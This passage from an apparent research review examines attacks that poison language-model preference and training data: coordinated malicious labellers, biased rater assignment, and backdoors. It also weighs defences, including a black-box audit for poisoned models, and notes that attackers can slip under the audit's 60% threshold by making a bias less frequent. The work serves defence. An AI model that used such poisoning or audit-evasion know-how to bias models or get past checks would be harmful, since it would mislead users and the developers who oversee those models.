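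Malicious labellers with different aims partly cancel each other out, so they gain influence by agreeing on a target. They gain more by coordinating which pairs they label. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs with three labels each, attackers who supply 5% of the labels have 3,000 votes. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the attackers have a majority on about 145 pairs. If they can choose their pairs and put two votes on each, they control 1,500. They would control only 1,000 if each pair had a single label, so majority voting can help attackers when labellers choose their own work.

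Random assignment also protects against the person who assigns raters to items. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who uses people's past ratings to decide who will judge what. Every rater answers honestly, and the organiser does not change how many items each person rates or how many raters each item gets. In tests on the safety of chatbot answers, an organiser who wanted more "unsafe" verdicts raised the trained model's rate of them by 63 percentage points in one design and by 5 to 9 points in the other three, though one of those smaller increases could easily have been chance. The organiser needs the raters' records and control of the assignments, but not the model's weights. In a separate task on rating road hazards, fixing some of the assignments in advance by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the organiser's influence.

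Screening out unreliable raters can itself alter the preference data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who excludes raters to prevent bias may therefore change the model's values more than a small group of attackers could, even if none of the excluded raters was malicious.

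Developers can instead try to give labellers an incentive to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe earlier proposals to do this through payment rules, but they consider payments impractical in many cases. Such payments would also do little to deter someone whom a company or political group is paying to lie.

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the example answers and the reward model's preference pairs from different sources, because their clean reward model rarely picked biased answers when these were in the minority. But they did not train a model on the clean reward model's choices.

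In the same study, the clean reward model preferred the poisoned answer to the original good one in 65% of comparisons on the Reddit data, against 22% on the Anthropic data. A chatbot had written the poisoned answers, and they may have read better than Reddit comments. This matters less when all the competing answers come from the same model, but a developer who used such a reward model to select the best example answers might well keep the poisoned ones and delete the originals.

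Developers can train some skills without outside preferences. Sanderson and colleagues point out that one form of reinforcement learning scores answers with fixed rules instead of outside labels, so attackers cannot bias it with false labels. That suits mathematics, where a program can check the result, but no such rule can decide whether an answer about immigration is fair.

### Checking the finished model

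Developers can also look for bias after training. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audited 216 models poisoned with attacks based on *PoisonForge*. The auditor needs only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base model, not the weights or the training data.

The auditor first gives the base model and the fine-tuned model prompts from 141 kinds of task and finds the three on which their predictions for the next token differ most. The auditor then collects many answers to those tasks and searches for words or phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's. If one of them appears in at least 60% of the answers, the auditor reports the fine-tuned model as poisoned.

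Sun and colleagues found that detection correlated closely with the strength of the attack, with few false alarms on clean models. Reading the models' internal states did not help them find the poisoned task, so an outside auditor who cannot read those states is at no great disadvantage.

The 60% threshold lets weaker attacks through. The average attack on poems in *PoisonForge* succeeded in about 39% of answers, and a model with that much bias would pass this audit. The audit could also miss a political slant, which might never repeat a phrase, and it works only if the poisoned task is on the auditor's list. It is a good way to catch heavy-handed advertising, but an attacker could evade it by making the bias less frequent, which takes little skill.

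A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. The repair method in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) still worked when the trigger was an ordinary phrase, and the repaired model's accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of a clean model's. Fendley and colleagues note that further training on clean data can also weaken or remove some poisons.

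### Attackers who know the defence

The most direct test of the objection is to compare attackers who know how a defence works with attackers who don't. Few researchers have done this for alignment data. Sun and colleagues tested attacks adapted to their audit, but on only 12 models. The clearest results come from related problems.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested a filter for the web passages that a chatbot retrieves when it answers. Attackers who optimised their text against the filter succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. Existing attacks did worse against the same filter, so knowing the defence clearly helped, but attackers succeeded more often when there was no filter. The test favoured questions on which earlier attacks had worked, so it may overstate the danger. The optimisation also takes a lot of computing, which would put it beyond most amateurs.

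Knowing the defence can also help an attacker very little. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data used to train models to connect images with text, and tests it against attackers who had the same software as the defender. Some of their adapted attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases even with the filter switched off, because the changes meant to hide the poison had also weakened it.

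In the closest comparison for language-model training data, Graf and colleagues found that feedback from the public filters gave planted web comments no significant advantage. Those filters remove low-quality pages and are not designed to catch poison, so the result cannot be extended to a developer who screens for political or commercial bias.
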